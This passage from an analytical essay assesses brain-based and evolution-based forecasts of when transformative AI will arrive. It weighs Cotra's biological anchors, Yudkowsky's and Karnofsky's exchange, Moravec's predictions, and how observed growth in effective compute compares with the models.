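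Evidence against the claim about small networks appeared within a year. In late 2021, researchers published EfficientZero, a system based on DeepMind's MuZero that learned Atari video games from two hours of play each. On the typical game, it scored higher than human testers who had practised for a similar time. A DeepMind program from 2015 had needed about 38 days of play per game. EfficientZero builds a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead, which takes more computation but lets it learn more from each hour of real play. This was good evidence that researchers could make rapid progress on data efficiency, though only in simple games that award points often.

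Language models are trained on far more text than a person could read, and the gap has grown. Reading DeepSeek-V3's training text would take a person nearly 5,000 lifetimes, compared with about 100 for the earlier GPT-3's. These figures somewhat overstate how inefficiently the models learn, because no person learns dozens of languages, law, medicine and programming all at once, and a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Still, developers improved the models mainly by supplying more data and computation, without first having to make them learn like a child.

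By 2026 this had weakened the claim that an AI must learn from as little data as humans do to perform transformative work. Kokotajlo's list of jobs that a data-hungry AI supposedly could not do included writing papers on AI theory. In November 2026 OpenAI published a lower bound for matrix multiplication that an AI model had proved, which is similar theoretical work. But mathematics suits a data-hungry AI, because a computer can check formal proofs with little computation, so a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can afford.

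Managing a company offers no such practice. A manager makes few major decisions, may wait years to see the results, and cannot repeat a decision under the same conditions. Cotra tried to represent this difficulty with long horizons, and the objection from data efficiency is still strong here. An AI could get around the difficulty if skills learned from text, simulations and short tasks carry over to long projects. Otherwise, it will have to learn from about as few examples as a person does.

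## Whether a brain estimate can still serve as an upper limit

The comparisons with flight, cars and other machines barely constrain r, the ratio of an AGI's operations to a brain's. Some defenders of brain-based forecasts reply that they don't need to know r. They accept that an AI will probably work quite differently from a brain, and use biology only to estimate an amount of computation that would be enough for AGI.

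### A costly route or a cheaper one

If a taxi to the airport costs $40, anyone with $40 can get there, and someone who finds a bus will pay less. The taxi fare is an upper limit on the cost of the trip, even though it can't be used to work out how a bus uses fuel. Cotra applied the same reasoning to transformative AI, writing that once somebody can afford to develop it by the route in her report, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, grants that developers almost certainly won't build AI in the way the estimate assumes, but still finds the estimate useful.

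Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers know a route to transformative AI, at least in outline, that would succeed with a certain amount of computation.
2. Somebody will eventually be able to afford that much, along with the data, memory and labour that the route needs.
3. Anyone who can afford the route and wants the result will take it, unless they have a cheaper one.
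4. So by the time the route is affordable, transformative AI takes at most that much computation, whatever method produces it.

This reasoning does not assume that an AI uses computation as a brain does, so the twenty-watt argument does not refute it. Karnofsky complained that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at the assumption that developers will use today's methods, which Cotra's report does not make. Because each premise is only probable, the result is a soft upper limit, which the true requirement probably falls below.

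Cotra used the argument more cautiously than Karnofsky did. Alone, it implies that her probabilities of transformative AI by a given date are too low, since someone may first find a method that needs less computation. But a laboratory with enough computation might still lack the data, or need years for testing and regulatory approval. For that reason, she expected her model's probability to be too high for 2025. She expected it to be too low for 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different method by then. On balance she treated the output as "a rough central estimate", although some of her technical advisers thought it was on the low side.

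An upper limit is most useful in arguing with people who think AI needs more computation than anyone will be able to buy. A reader of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* observed that many well-informed people treat the biological figures as minimums, and so expect to wait until 2100 or later. A carefully researched maximum gives them a reason to consider earlier dates. Such a maximum is no reason to expect AI later, and Karnofsky agreed that people who expect AI soon on other grounds need not change their minds because of Cotra's report.

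### What the brain proves

The premise that researchers know a route carries most of the weight. Biology might support any of three claims about it, which are easy to confuse:

- Some algorithm produces human intelligence with as much computation as the brain uses.
- Methods that researchers already know would produce it with about that much.
- Methods that researchers already know would produce it with far more.

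If a computer can reproduce what neurons do, the brain proves that some algorithm works with no more computation than the brain uses. On Carlsmith's central estimate, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run that algorithm, and 10^24 FLOP is enough for it to learn what a person learns in 32 years, starting from whatever evolution built in. The brain also proves that 20 watts is enough to run a mind, but knowing this doesn't enable anyone to build one. Such proofs limit only what a designer with perfect knowledge would need. Today's researchers may need much more computation, because they don't know the algorithm.

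Byrnes has argued for a particularly low upper limit. He thinks an algorithm like the brain's could probably run on one gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. As part of his argument, he guesses that at least about a tenth of the cortex mainly holds information that a 2022 language model also holds, which suggests that the whole cortex does not hold vastly more than such a model.

One commenter replied that this assumes the conclusion, because it takes for granted that a 2022 model already stored everything human-level language requires. Another, an engineer who works on AI chips, allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections between neurons. That makes 68 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 960 data-centre chips, costing $24 million in total. Byrnes answered that counting synapses probably overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Several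 neighbouring synapses may act together as one connection, and a programmer doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. That correction would reduce the estimate to 68 to 680 gigabytes, which is still more than the gaming card holds but would fit in one large server.

The missing algorithm matters more here than the size of the machine, because many companies could buy either the gaming card or the 960 chips but none would know what brain-like program to run.

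Kosoy identified two assumptions that would turn the existence proof into a forecast. The first is that researchers always find the best algorithm for a given amount of computation soon after that much becomes available. They would then match the brain once they had as much computation as it uses, or sooner if a better algorithm than the brain's exists. The second is that evolution could not have found a kind of algorithm that people can't discover. Kosoy was doubtful, pointing out in 2021 that computers had already passed Moravec's figure for the brain without reaching human-level AI.

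The evidence so far is against the claim that known methods can match human abilities with no more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime. Training Grok 4 took hundreds of times the central estimate of that amount, and the resulting model could not do everything a person can. The claim can be defended a little longer only by someone who prefers high estimates for the brain.

So the upper limit depends on the claim that known methods would work with much more computation. Cotra estimates the amount at 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP under her neural-network hypotheses and 10^41 FLOP under her evolution anchor. The brain is weak evidence for this claim, because an efficient algorithm in nature does not show that a different algorithm will succeed if given ten million times as much computation.

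### Whether known methods would work at any price

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky answers that the architecture may not be able to produce human intelligence at all. He suspected that a network with exactly GPT-3's design, enlarged to Cotra's brain-sized model and trained with the techniques of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. It would behave as he imagined GPT-4 would, "but not much better". If he is right, the calculation doesn't provide an upper limit, because that architecture would not reach human intelligence even with the estimated amount of computation.

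Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT-3's design would be a strong contender, given enormous amounts of computation and a few decades to invent improvements and training environments, though he did not defend the exact design either. Yudkowsky had called the assumption that the architecture could work tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky wrote that a slightly modified version of that assumption, while still tentative, was probably true.

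A definition that Cotra gave in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* shows that the two men were partly talking about different things. To define the computation required for a task in a given year, she imagines a team about as large as the one that built AlphaGo. The team has roughly two to five years and can spend any amount of money, even more than exists in the world, on computation, data and unskilled labour. The requirement is the amount of computation the team would buy under the cheapest plan that works.

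This definition counts as known any method that good researchers could work out in a few years with those resources. If the first network stopped improving, they could change its design. That makes the premise easier to believe than Yudkowsky's version, but harder to test, since nobody can give a research team from 2020 a quadrillion dollars and see what it does.

Kokotajlo tried to answer the question with a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, where an OOM is an order of magnitude. He asks what would happen over the next five years if every AI developer suddenly had a trillion times as much computation as in 2020, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind could use 10^35 FLOP on a program like its StarCraft player, OpenAI could use as much on a language model, and students would have a trillion times as much computation on their laptops.

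The essay describes several projects that might follow. One, Skunkworks, would make engineering simulations a million times as detailed or extensive and use the other factor of a million to search through designs by artificial evolution. Kokotajlo bases his guess that 10^35 FLOP would be enough on these projects, and he challenges doubters to explain why every one of them would fail.

A reviewer answered that the scenarios describe how developers would use the computation but not what they would achieve with it. The reviewer said that Skunkworks amounts to the observation that more computation would be useful for engineering simulations, without specifying what those simulations would achieve. This criticism is fair. The thought experiment makes it harder to be sure that a trillionfold increase would accomplish nothing, but a doubtful reader could reasonably remain doubtful.

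Events since 2021 fit Karnofsky's view on this point better than Yudkowsky's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's assumptions have held up in most cases where people challenged them at the time. Models have improved far beyond GPT-4, and developers achieved this by modifying deep learning and spending more on it, much as Karnofsky expected. Because they changed both the architecture and the training, nobody has tested Yudkowsky's prediction about the exact GPT-3 design.

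Continued improvement doesn't prove that AI systems will eventually match human abilities. Karnofsky describes two possible obstacles that no amount of computation would remove. Developers may be unable to obtain suitable data or training environments for some crucial tasks, and a network may be unable to learn some tasks even from a vast amount of trial and error.

### Evolution as the outer limit

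Someone who distrusts deep learning can appeal to evolution instead, since it has produced intelligence once. If researchers could simulate the whole process, they would have a way to produce intelligence that doesn't depend on any theory of how minds work.

Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher who set out to interpret Yudkowsky's position, accepts that simulating evolution in enough detail would be a way to get AGI, so the computation it would take is an upper limit. But he thinks the limit has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, because evolution and human research search the space of possible designs along fundamentally different paths. Evolution keeps whatever small changes happen to help, while researchers can act on insights. The length of one path is evidence about the other only if somebody shows how they are connected. That would require measuring both searches in the same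 units and then converting the result into computation, and Shimi doesn't see anyone doing either.

Another commenter objected that the paths are already connected because AI researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain. Shimi replied that taking apart a finished brain to learn from it is nothing like evolving one.

Karnofsky's reply was better. He argued that the computation one process uses can be a sensible guess at the most another will need, even if the two are very different. People can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. But the upper limit depends on people being able to follow evolution's approach if every other one failed.

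It is far from certain that Cotra's evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP is an upper limit, because it covers only the animals' nervous systems, and a simulation also has to provide a world for them to live in. If simulating an average animal's surroundings took a hundred times as much computation as simulating its brain, the total would be about 10^43 FLOP. The world might take less computation than that if a crude one is good enough, but Cotra accepts that it would take far more than storing text or running an Atari game.

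Evolution may also have been lucky. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, so its evolution here doesn't show that it would usually evolve again. If one rerun of evolution in a million produced intelligence, researchers would need 10^47 FLOP on average. Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the criticisms of the evolution anchor in a draft report for a 2023 mentorship programme. They also tried replacing Cotra's method with an estimate based on thermodynamics.

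Nobody is going to pay for such a simulation in any case. In the discussion of Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, one participant looked up the estimated speed of a hypothetical computer powered by solar panels around the whole Sun. That computer would need about a year to perform 10^43 operations. A critic in the same discussion asked what anyone could usefully conclude about dates from a limit so far out of reach.

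A defender answered by imagining that every country agrees to ban AI experiments that use more than ten times as much computation as the largest so far, and that somebody then proves a hundred times as much would be enough for human-level AI. On this view, people should then expect AI sooner, even though nobody will ever run the experiment at a hundred times, because a decade or so of further research may well reduce the computation needed to ten times.

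The critic accepted the story but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from it. Programmers often find a way to make an existing algorithm ten times as efficient, so an upper limit of 100 units of computation is useful evidence about what can be done with 10. Savings of very many orders of magnitude nearly always come from switching to a different class of algorithm, and the computation the old algorithm needs is then a poor guide to what the new one needs. The evolution anchor exceeds any affordable amount of computation by very many orders of magnitude.

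### Spreading the unknown evenly

Another participant replied that even a distant limit changes the probabilities. If 10^23 FLOP is too little for some task and 10^43 is enough, and we know nothing else, then it is reasonable to give a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough. This treats every order of magnitude between the two figures as equally likely to contain the true requirement:

chance that 10^x FLOP is enough = (x − a) ÷ (b − a)

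Here 10^a FLOP is known to be too little and 10^b FLOP is known to be enough. With a at 24 and b at 43, the range spans 19 orders of magnitude, and each has about a 5% chance of containing the requirement. A developer who goes from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP covers four of them, so the chance of reaching the requirement is 4 ÷ 19, or 21%. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Epoch AI has estimated, that increase takes about four years.

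The table shows how the answer depends on the two ends of the range.

| Known to be too little (FLOP) | Known to be enough (FLOP) | Chance per order of magnitude | Chance within the next four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^41 | 5.9% | 24% |
| 10^24 | 10^43 | 5.3% | 21% |
| 10^24 | 10^60 | 2.8% | 11% |
| 10^27 | 10^43 | 6.3% | 25% |

The critic had asked what would be different if Cotra had put the computation evolution needed at 10^60. On this reasoning, the chance for the next four orders of magnitude would fall by about half, which the defender considered a large change. The last row shows that if developers reach 10^27 without success, the probability for the orders of magnitude they have ruled out moves to the remaining ones, making each more likely than before.

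Similarly, suppose somebody who knows little about construction guesses that a planned bridge will need anywhere from 100 tons of steel to a billion, then learns that the world's longest bridge took 450,000 tons. That rules out almost half of the orders of magnitude in that range and nearly doubles the probability of each one left, even though the new bridge will probably look nothing like the longest one.

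Evidence for an upper limit should also support figures somewhat below it. Most reasons for thinking that 12 more orders of magnitude would be enough are nearly as good for 11 and only slightly weaker for ten, so it would be odd to think success very likely at 12 and very unlikely at 11. Defenders conclude that an upper limit shifts probability towards the low end of the range, where developers will be working.

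The calculation makes two strong assumptions. It treats both ends of the range as certain, though 10^43 is uncertain for the reasons above. It also assumes that the probability should be spread evenly over orders of magnitude. If we spread it evenly over the number of FLOP instead, 90% would fall between 10^42 and 10^43, and the next four orders of magnitude would get almost none.

Few people would do that with a quantity this uncertain, but the defender did not always use orders of magnitude either. For a range from 2^(2^10) to 2^(2^100), the defender would put the midpoint near 2^(2^50), while an even spread over orders of magnitude would put it near 2^(2^99). Ignorance alone doesn't determine which scale to use, so choosing one requires a judgement about the problem.

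The critic rejected the whole approach because the probabilities it produces don't match those of any actual method. Simulating evolution, for example, does not have a 21% chance of working with 10^28 FLOP, a ten-trillionth of what Cotra thinks it needs. In a related discussion, someone else pointed out that an evolutionary run with only ten to a hundred creatures has almost no chance of succeeding, though spreading the probability evenly would give that step about 4%. The critic agreed that larger neural networks have a real chance of succeeding within the next few orders of magnitude, but said the compute needed for evolution is not an upper limit on what they need, since they might level off before succeeding.

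The defender was estimating how much computation would be needed by whichever method works first, even if nobody has thought of it yet. Evolution only sets the upper end of the range. That answers the objection about evolutionary runs with a hundred creatures, but the defender still has to estimate the middle of the range from experience of how much algorithms improve once people know a slow one.

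The saving from a better algorithm varies widely between problems. If a puzzle takes 20 moves, with ten choices at each, trying every sequence means checking 10^20 of them. Searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet takes only about 2 × 10^10 steps. That is close to the midpoint of an even spread across orders of magnitude, starting at one step. Twenty cards have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so the same kind of spread would have its midpoint at about 1.6 billion steps, but a good sorting method needs fewer than 70 comparisons.

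The defender said that savings such as going from 10^40 operations to 10^30 seem routine in traditional computer science, for example in graph problems, but had far fewer examples from machine learning, and none as clear-cut. The defender added that nobody would rely on the even spread alone, but that 20% for the next four orders of magnitude was still a better estimate than most communities had. The 21% is best read as what someone should believe before looking at how AI is progressing.

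### Whether an estimate can be both uninformative and too high

Yudkowsky made two criticisms of Cotra's forecast that are hard to reconcile. He said that the calculation is no guide at all to when AGI will arrive, and also that it predictably overestimates how long that will take. His imaginary opponents point this out. If the route in the report would work with roughly the stated amount of computation, the estimate is a soft upper limit that later discoveries will lower. But if there is so much we don't know that the route could need far more computation, the estimate isn't a limit, and nobody can call it predictably too high.

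Yudkowsky conceded that "there's some justice to that" and revised his position. He now held that the biological estimate, on its own terms, gives very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late, based on his own view of AI.

The revised position is consistent, because a person can consider the basis of an estimate irrelevant and still have other evidence that the estimate is too high. But Yudkowsky's confidence in a lower requirement then has to come from his own expectations about how knowledge will grow, and he says nobody can graph that growth.

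He had also relied on something like the upper-limit argument. In the scene set in 2020, he recalls thinking in 2006 that 10^43 operations was ridiculously high, because re-running evolution took an extreme amount of computation and appealed to people with no idea how to design a mind. He thought any knowledge of how to design one should lead to a method that needed less. Cotra reasons similarly about neural networks, as another route that requires a lot of computation.

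For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested using two figures instead of one. Developers with no understanding would need roughly as much computation to build AGI as evolution used, while those with a great deal of understanding might need only as much as one brain uses. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls from evolution's figure towards the brain's. He says gradient descent has already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude.

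If we take 10^43 FLOP for evolution and 10^24 for a brain's lifetime, the 2020 requirement of 10^33 was slightly more than halfway from the first figure to the second, counting in orders of magnitude. Better algorithms that cut the requirement threefold a year would cover the remaining nine orders in about 19 years. Developers could also buy more computation, so they would not have to wait that long. Effective compute, which combines both kinds of progress, would reach the 2020 requirement in a little over nine years, or around 2029, if it started from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP and grew 10.7-fold a year.

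Yudkowsky warns against calculations like these. He calls both figures bad anchors and describes the suggestion as a clever argument to help people who are making a mistake get a slightly better answer. It is meant to make them notice that the requirement is falling and ask what might lower it next. He doesn't think anyone can tell how far along the line researchers are, since some may know things they haven't published.

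Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's model already works this way. It puts almost all its probability between the lifetime and evolution anchors, and shifts that probability downwards over time. He thought halving the requirement every two and a half years was too slow, because it leaves out the major ideas that come along about once a decade. In his own forecasts, he replaces Cotra's six hypotheses with his own probabilities for each order of magnitude, using the biological figures as one of several influences. Shimi answered that this doesn't escape Yudkowsky's objection, because Kokotajlo still needs evidence about how much computation AGI takes, wherever he gets his probabilities.

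## How brain-based forecasts have fared

Since the 1970s, people have used the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and some of the predicted dates have passed. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with a forecast that seems to have failed outright. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach the 10^13 operations per second that his 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated for the brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to a footnote, but no one had human-level AI to run on them.

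### What Moravec predicted

By either of two estimates of the brain's computing power, researchers had brain-scale hardware well before anyone knew how to use it. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that several supercomputers exceeded the lower estimate, 10^13 operations per second, by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech did so in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith later gave as his central estimate for the brain.

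In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano said that reading Moravec as predicting AI for 2010 was uncharitable and probably mistaken. In a passage Christiano found, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Christiano interpreted this as a prediction that AI would transform the world some time between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

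Page 68 of Moravec's book has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, though readers disagreed about whether it refers to intelligent machines or only to cheap hardware. On page 70, Moravec predicts that in half a century robots will work alongside people, and that they will reason far better than humans but see and move only about as well.

Gwern added that Moravec expected research to begin in earnest only once researchers could afford the hardware, and that Moravec did not say how long the research would then take. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) supports this reading. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument by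 1998, as his 1988 prediction came to look less likely. But the passages from 1988 already point to about 2030, so Christiano and Gwern have the stronger case.

Moravec's predicted dates changed a great deal over his career. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that machines might equal humans within about a decade. Elon University's database of predictions records a 1995 *Wired* headline that gave his date as 2040, and his *Rise of the Robots* (1999) put it at 2050.

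| Written | Prediction | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Human equivalence, perhaps within the next decade | About 10 |
| 1988 | Human equivalence in 40 years | 40 |
| 1995 | Robots as smart as people by 2040 | 45 |
| 1998 | Affordable hardware for humanlike robots in the 2020s | 22–32 |
| 1999 | Robots start to rival human intelligence by 2050 | 51 |

Over the same period his estimate for the brain rose from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. If computers double in speed every 18 months to two years, that hundredfold increase adds only 10 to 13 years to the forecast, but his predicted dates slipped by about 60 years. Most of the delay came from his assumptions about money and effort. In the 1970s he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme that would wire together a million small computers for a few billion dollars. By the 1980s he no longer expected such a project.

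His hardware forecast did well. By 2020 a $700 graphics card could do about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the computing power he had predicted for $1,000 by 2030 arrived roughly ten years early. Kurzweil's forecast did less well. According to Yudkowsky, he expected a $1,000 computer in 2023 to do 2 × 10^16 operations per second, but a $1,600 graphics card of that time did about 8 × 10^13, or about 400 times less per dollar.

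The figure of 10^13 also looks better now than it did in 2010. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 × 10^10 FLOP for each word or word fragment it writes, so writing 100 of them a second takes 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Moravec's figure is enough to run a good language model of 2024 much faster than a person can talk. The model would not run on a $1,000 computer, though, because it takes up nearly 700 gigabytes of memory. Moravec had assumed that memory would grow in proportion to speed, at about one byte for each instruction per second, as it had since the first electronic computers. By that rule, a computer with the 2020 graphics card would have 30 terabytes of memory, about a thousand times what a typical one has.

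In 1998 Moravec also came close to describing how companies would make such models. He expected big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to work through large training sets and distil the results into programs that anyone could copy. This undermines his argument about the $20 million supercomputer, because a company that can copy the result has good reason to spend far more than one worker is worth. A factory computer a thousand times as fast as his 10^14 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, a seventh of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

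### How good a forecast it was

Karnofsky thinks Moravec's forecast was impressive, even if it is read as 2010 to 2020. He compares it with most people's belief in 1988 that AI was far off and could be ignored, and with other attempts to predict, decades ahead, a technology that nobody had a plan for building. When he wrote this, Karnofsky's own median for transformative AI was about 2060. If AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as he thought Yudkowsky expected, Moravec did even better.

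The writer Charles Platt once joked that people always predict strong AI in 30 years' time, and Yudkowsky points out that Cotra's median, 2052, was about 30 years away when she wrote. Karnofsky replied that the record of past forecasts doesn't fit Platt's joke very closely, and that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades. He may be right, but that is a low standard for brain-based forecasts, because anyone could have given the same answer without studying the brain.

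Christiano's stronger point in Moravec's favour was that nobody can say a method never works without naming another that has done better. The obvious rival forecasts were not independent of Moravec's. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he based this largely on the trend in hardware, for which he cited Moravec. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a brain-based case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which still has seven years to run. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, which he quotes against himself, put the arrival of self-improving AI at 2020.

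Moravec's clearest success was in an argument with his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy. In the 1970s, McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, while Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too slow. Everything that has since worked in vision, speech and language has used far more computation than those computers could supply. McCarthy may still have been right about what is possible in principle, as Yudkowsky suggests by imagining a textbook for building AI on a 1995 home computer, but researchers who relied on that view would have waited a long time for results.

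### The growth rate in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's original median date is still 26 years away, but most forecasters no longer consider it plausible. In his February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that most estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

Alexander relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox assessed a later version of Cotra's model, made by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it was growing 10.7-fold.

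Brain-based forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, even though few people in 2020 foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs to stop lengthening in about 2027, when they will reach nine months and extending them further will no longer be worthwhile.

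The biggest error was in algorithms, which Cotra and Davidson expected to become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She started from the study of AlexNet, which found that the computation needed to match it had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure progress on a transformative task, which may also combine several separate problems. Alexander explains the error by saying that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, and that algorithms have advanced much faster at the frontier.

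Alexander describes the forecast as crossing about 12 orders of magnitude. The next table shows roughly how long that takes from 2020 at different growth rates, ignoring any limit on spending.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run trends | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| The same, with AlexNet's 16-month halving | 3.1-fold | 24 | 2044 |
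| Alexander's figure for the forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with threefold gains from algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The first row comes within two years of Cotra's published median. The second suggests that her caution about the AlexNet result added only about six years of error, and that relying on AlexNet at all added more.

Two early critics noticed the weakness in Cotra's forecast for algorithms. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued mainly that the model was mostly a restatement of Moore's law, which Alexander thinks was a mistaken criticism, but also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster. He also objected that Cotra had entered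 the rates of progress as fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates explain only about half of that change. By Crox's account, they move the date of full automation from 2040, the starting point in the online version of the model, to late 2034. The rest comes from cutting the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Crox got the lower figure by guessing that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and then applying Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. The threshold in the version that gives 2030 is therefore extrapolated from what existing AI can do instead of from the brain.

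### Why the anchors made little difference

Alexander found that removing most of Cotra's anchors barely changes the result. The highest and lowest cancel out, and the one he considers most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average. He suggests that the model may have worked as intended, so that a weighted average of guesses was close to the truth, or that Cotra may have been lucky.

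This finding supports the anchors less than it seems to. If guesses are spread fairly evenly around a middle value, removing the outer ones does not change the average, whether or not the middle value is right. A better test is to calculate the date each anchor gives on its own. The table does this, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and again ignoring limits on spending.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Date at 2.5-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
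|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, raw figure | 10^24 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2039 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2064 | 2037 |

Progress has been faster than Cotra expected, so the choice of anchor matters less. With the expected growth, choosing between the adjusted anchors could move the forecast date by 33 years, so Alexander exaggerates when he says that the difference hardly registers. With the actual growth, the same choice moves the date by 13 years, and the middle four anchors all give dates between 2027 and 2034.

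The estimate of the brain's own FLOP/s affected the forecast even less. A tenfold error in it would change the date by less than two years at the recent rate of growth. The raw lifetime anchor, which takes the comparison with biology most literally, gives a date that passed long ago. Without the seven to 14 orders of magnitude that Cotra added, the forecast would have predicted AGI in 2021.

### The largest training runs

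In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is somewhat faster than the 3.6-fold annual growth in Alexander's table, which also accounts for plans for the coming years.

Cotra stated her anchors at 2020 levels of know-how, so we have to allow for better algorithms before comparing these runs with them. In the table, we assume a threefold gain each year. The last column uses tests by METR, a research group that measures how long software tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

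| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of a brain's 10^24 | Equivalent at 2020 know-how | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 | 3 × 10^23 | About 10 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | 4 × 10^26 | About 5 minutes |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 10^29 | Nearly 2 hours |

Google's PaLM (2022), trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, was one of the first models to pass the raw lifetime figure. It could explain jokes and answer many exam questions, but it also made elementary mistakes in reasoning. Leading models passed the adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 in about 2024, in equivalent terms. They were useful assistants that could write short programs, but they were not transformative. Cotra had given this anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure does little to weaken her forecast, but it is evidence against the view that a brain's lifetime of computation,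 with a generous allowance for inefficiency, would be enough for transformative AI.

Companies no longer publish the size of their largest training runs, but the size of their data centres gives a rough limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could train GPT-4 about 70 times in the 90 to 100 days the original took. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, and Lee expected it to have more than double the Atlanta site's capacity by the end of the year. A run of the same length at Colossus 2 would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to 3 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 know-how. That is a third of the short-horizon anchor, the lowest of Cotra's neural-network hypotheses.

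Alexander considers the short-horizon hypothesis already refuted, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and have not become AGI. But he confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs during training before it gets useful feedback. A language model that learned mainly by predicting one word at a time, with feedback after each, can now work on a program for hours. If anything, that supports the short-horizon hypothesis, which holds that training on quick feedback can produce the ability to do much longer tasks. The hypothesis will become doubtful if effective compute goes well past 10^31 FLOP without producing transformative AI.

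### How Yudkowsky's predictions did

Yudkowsky suspects that GPT-3's exact design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would level off at about GPT-4's abilities, but nobody has tested this. Cotra's brain-sized model would have 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 and several hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

The nearest thing to a test came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a conventional language model trained with roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-4. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 37% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, an improved version of GPT-4. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much smaller model trained differently, solved 87%. Enlarging the old design still helped, which counts against a hard ceiling at GPT-4's level, but changing the training method helped far more.

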